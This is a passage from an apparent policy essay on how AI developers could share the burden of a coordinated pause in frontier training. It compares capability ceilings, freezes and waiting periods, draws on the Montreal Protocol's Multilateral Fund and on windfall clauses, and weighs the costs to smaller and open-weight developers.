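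In this example, the followers gain what the leader loses, so the best total for the group is still 12 units. The followers could compensate the leader and still be better off, but each would prefer the others to pay. Money also can't make up for a developer's refusal to hold back. The United States could buy the defence that Luxembourg did not, but no amount of restraint by Anthropic can offset another developer's decision to publish dangerous weights.

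### Three developers and three rules

The leader's loss depends heavily on which rule the coalition adopts. Suppose three companies normally advance at the same speed, with the second two months and the third five months behind the leader.

Under a capability ceiling set at the leader's present level, the leader stops immediately, while the second company continues for two months before reaching the ceiling and the third for five. If the ceiling lasts six months, the leader pauses for six months, the second company for four and the third for one.

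Under an equal freeze, all three stop work for six months. They restart in the same order with the same gaps.

A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would probably affect only the leader. If the leader must wait three months before using its new model for research, and works at half speed with older models in the meantime, it makes six weeks of progress while its two followers each make three months of progress. This assumes that neither follower gets far enough ahead of the leader's last model to trigger a wait of its own.

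| Rule | Second company's gap at the end | Third company's gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month ceiling | None | None |
| Six-month freeze | Two months | Five months |
| Three-month wait for the leader alone | Half a month | Three and a half months |

The leader would favour the freeze. The third company would favour a ceiling if it lasted at least five months. The second company wants to catch the leader without being caught, so it would favour the wait, which preserves its three-month advantage over the third company. It might also accept a ceiling of two or three months, but not one of six.

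Small changes in wording can change who bears the burden. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* says Amodei's proposed wait covers "significantly more capable" models. If that means more capable than any existing model, only the leader waits, but if it means more capable than the same company's last model, all three companies wait and the gaps between them largely remain. Pachocki's limit on perplexity would be a ceiling, and no company can calculate what it would lose until someone sets the level.

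A freeze isn't perfectly neutral either. Companies will keep receiving chips they have already ordered, so the one with the most new hardware could move fastest when work resumes. A follower that normally learns from the leader's releases would also catch up more slowly under a ceiling than the example assumes.

The companies may find it easier to agree on a rule that takes effect in a year than on one that takes effect tomorrow. TechCentral.ie observes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. A company that doesn't know whether it will be first or third in a year has some reason to choose a rule it could accept in either position.

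### Dividing the burden fairly

Equal duration is the simplest principle. Everyone stops for three months, and outsiders can see whether the terms are the same. But a three-month pause would burden some companies much more than others. Google has advertising revenue to fall back on, while nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI. A start-up with four months of cash might not survive.

An ability-to-pay rule would put more of the burden on rich companies. This works well for dividing financial costs but badly for deciding how long each company must halt. If Google had to halt for six months because it is rich, and a smaller rival for only two, the rival could take the lead, even though having less money doesn't make its models safer.

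A coalition could instead ask each developer to bear costs in proportion to the risk it creates, much as environmental laws often make polluters pay. This would reward developers for making safer models. But the evidence of risk comes largely from the developers. The one that tests most thoroughly and reports every incident will look the most dangerous, so honest developers could bear more of the cost unless outsiders measure the risk.

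Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy charges each member according to how much it benefits. This gives every member a reason to support the right amount of restraint, provided that the members know how much each one values it. But nothing obliges members to tell the truth about this, and a member can pay less by pretending not to care. Charging by benefit also seems unfair, because the people who benefit most from a halt may be those most exposed to a danger that someone else is creating for profit.

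None of the four works for everything, so a coalition could divide time and money separately. If every member paused for the same length of time, their ranking would stay the same, which would make a halt easier for the leader to accept. Members could then contribute money for inspections, research and compensation in proportion to their revenue. The company in third place would object that equal pauses keep it there, so it would probably want some of that money.

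### How the Montreal Protocol paid for restraint

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of countries paying others to join a restriction. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Rich countries had produced most of them. India and China were just beginning to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and neither wanted to pay for a problem it had barely caused.

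The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India and China still did not join. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, to which richer countries contribute roughly in line with their assessed shares of the United Nations budget. It pays developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra expense of switching. If a factory needed a new production line, and one that used CFCs would cost $5 million while one without them would cost $6 million, the Fund could pay the $1 million difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

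Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and decisions need a majority of each group. Donors have paid in roughly $5 billion since 1991. The Fund has also paid to close factories. In 1999 the committee agreed to give China $150 million to end its CFC production.

The Protocol combined payments with trade penalties. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, could not sell to them either. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs from non-members. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their export markets. South Korea, which joined in 1992, exported refrigerators and cars and stood to lose substantial sales. These measures cost governments far less than the Fund did, but customs officers had to enforce them, and in the 1990s smugglers profited by moving CFCs from countries where production was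 still legal to countries where it was not.

Paying for restraint can also go wrong. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some factories had a reason to make extra refrigerant just for the waste. A fund that paid AI companies to cancel training runs would similarly give them a reason to plan runs they never meant to start.

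AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of incremental cost. Engineers could price a new refrigerator line because a substitute for CFCs existed, but a frontier model has no substitute, and only the developer knows what it expected to earn from one. A fund would do better to pay for things with a known price, such as inspections in poorer countries or the cancellation fees of a data centre that stopped a forbidden run.

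### Paying for restraint in AI

Developers can share models as well as money. Observer reports that Anthropic already offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical research. If a coalition halted general releases, its members could extend similar access to hospitals and security teams in countries with no developer, so that those countries would lose less from the delay. A halt in training would leave no new model to share, but the leader could license its best existing model to the followers on good terms. That would give them something to sell while the freeze kept them behind. The leader would have to prevent them from training their own models on its model's answers.

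The members could also pool safety research. If the halt ends only when monitoring improves, every member benefits from any member's results, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. To prevent this, each could contribute a fixed share of the computing power it had stopped using. A tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have been about $100 million a month. American competition law is fairly permissive about joint research, so this is one of the easier forms of cooperation to arrange. However, some safety work also makes models more useful, and a company might prefer to keep that work to itself.

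*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposed a windfall commitment, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In its illustration, a company gives nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away $209 billion. Anthropic, which made an operating loss last quarter, would give nothing, so a promise like this is easy to make now.

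Giving away part of the winnings could also weaken the temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 5 by training while its rival halts and 3 by halting too. It would have to give away more than two fifths of its winnings for halting to be the better choice, far more than the 10% or so in the $2 trillion example. But even a gift of 10% would make losing less bad for everyone else, which would give them less reason to race.

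The main weakness is that a company may change its mind once large sums are actually at stake. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit received shares instead.

A tax would be harder to escape. OpenAI itself suggested taxing profits from AI and creating a public wealth fund in April 2026 (The Rundown AI, *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*). In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the document a real improvement on earlier ones, but also pointed to lobbying by OpenAI executives for policies that suit the industry. A national wealth fund would do little for people in countries with no developer unless it also paid out abroad. The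 proposal also did not depend on anyone slowing down.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Companies that can't match the leaders' spending fear that they will bear costs the leaders have chosen. Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued in September that rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", The Indian Express reports. The fear has some basis, because the same cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose that audits, evaluators and secure computing clusters cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with Anthropic's recent sales of $17 billion a quarter, but 10% for one with sales of $200 million a year.

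Open-weight developers also can't comply with a rule that requires them to be able to withdraw a model, so such a rule would effectively ban their way of doing business. It would hurt their customers too. TechCentral.ie reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that directs developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending there, and would presumably receive more if the best open models disappeared.

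The usual reply is that the rules could apply only at the frontier, as Amodei proposes, so a small developer with a modest model would have no obligations under them. This reply is convincing for a speed limit, which is meant to slow the most advanced work.

The argument is much less convincing for a dangerous capability, because open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TechCentral.ie. A fixed capability threshold would stop an open model from supplying what the leaders had withheld. But as training became cheaper, small developers would reach the threshold too and face the costs that Gomez fears.

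The leading developers could pay those costs. If every large developer contributed to a public testing body in proportion to its revenue, the body could test small companies' models for free, much as the Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost of cleaner factories. An open-weight developer whose model failed would still be unable to publish it and would lose what it had spent on training. The body could reimburse part of that loss if the developer had registered the training run before it began and had not deliberately trained the model to fail.
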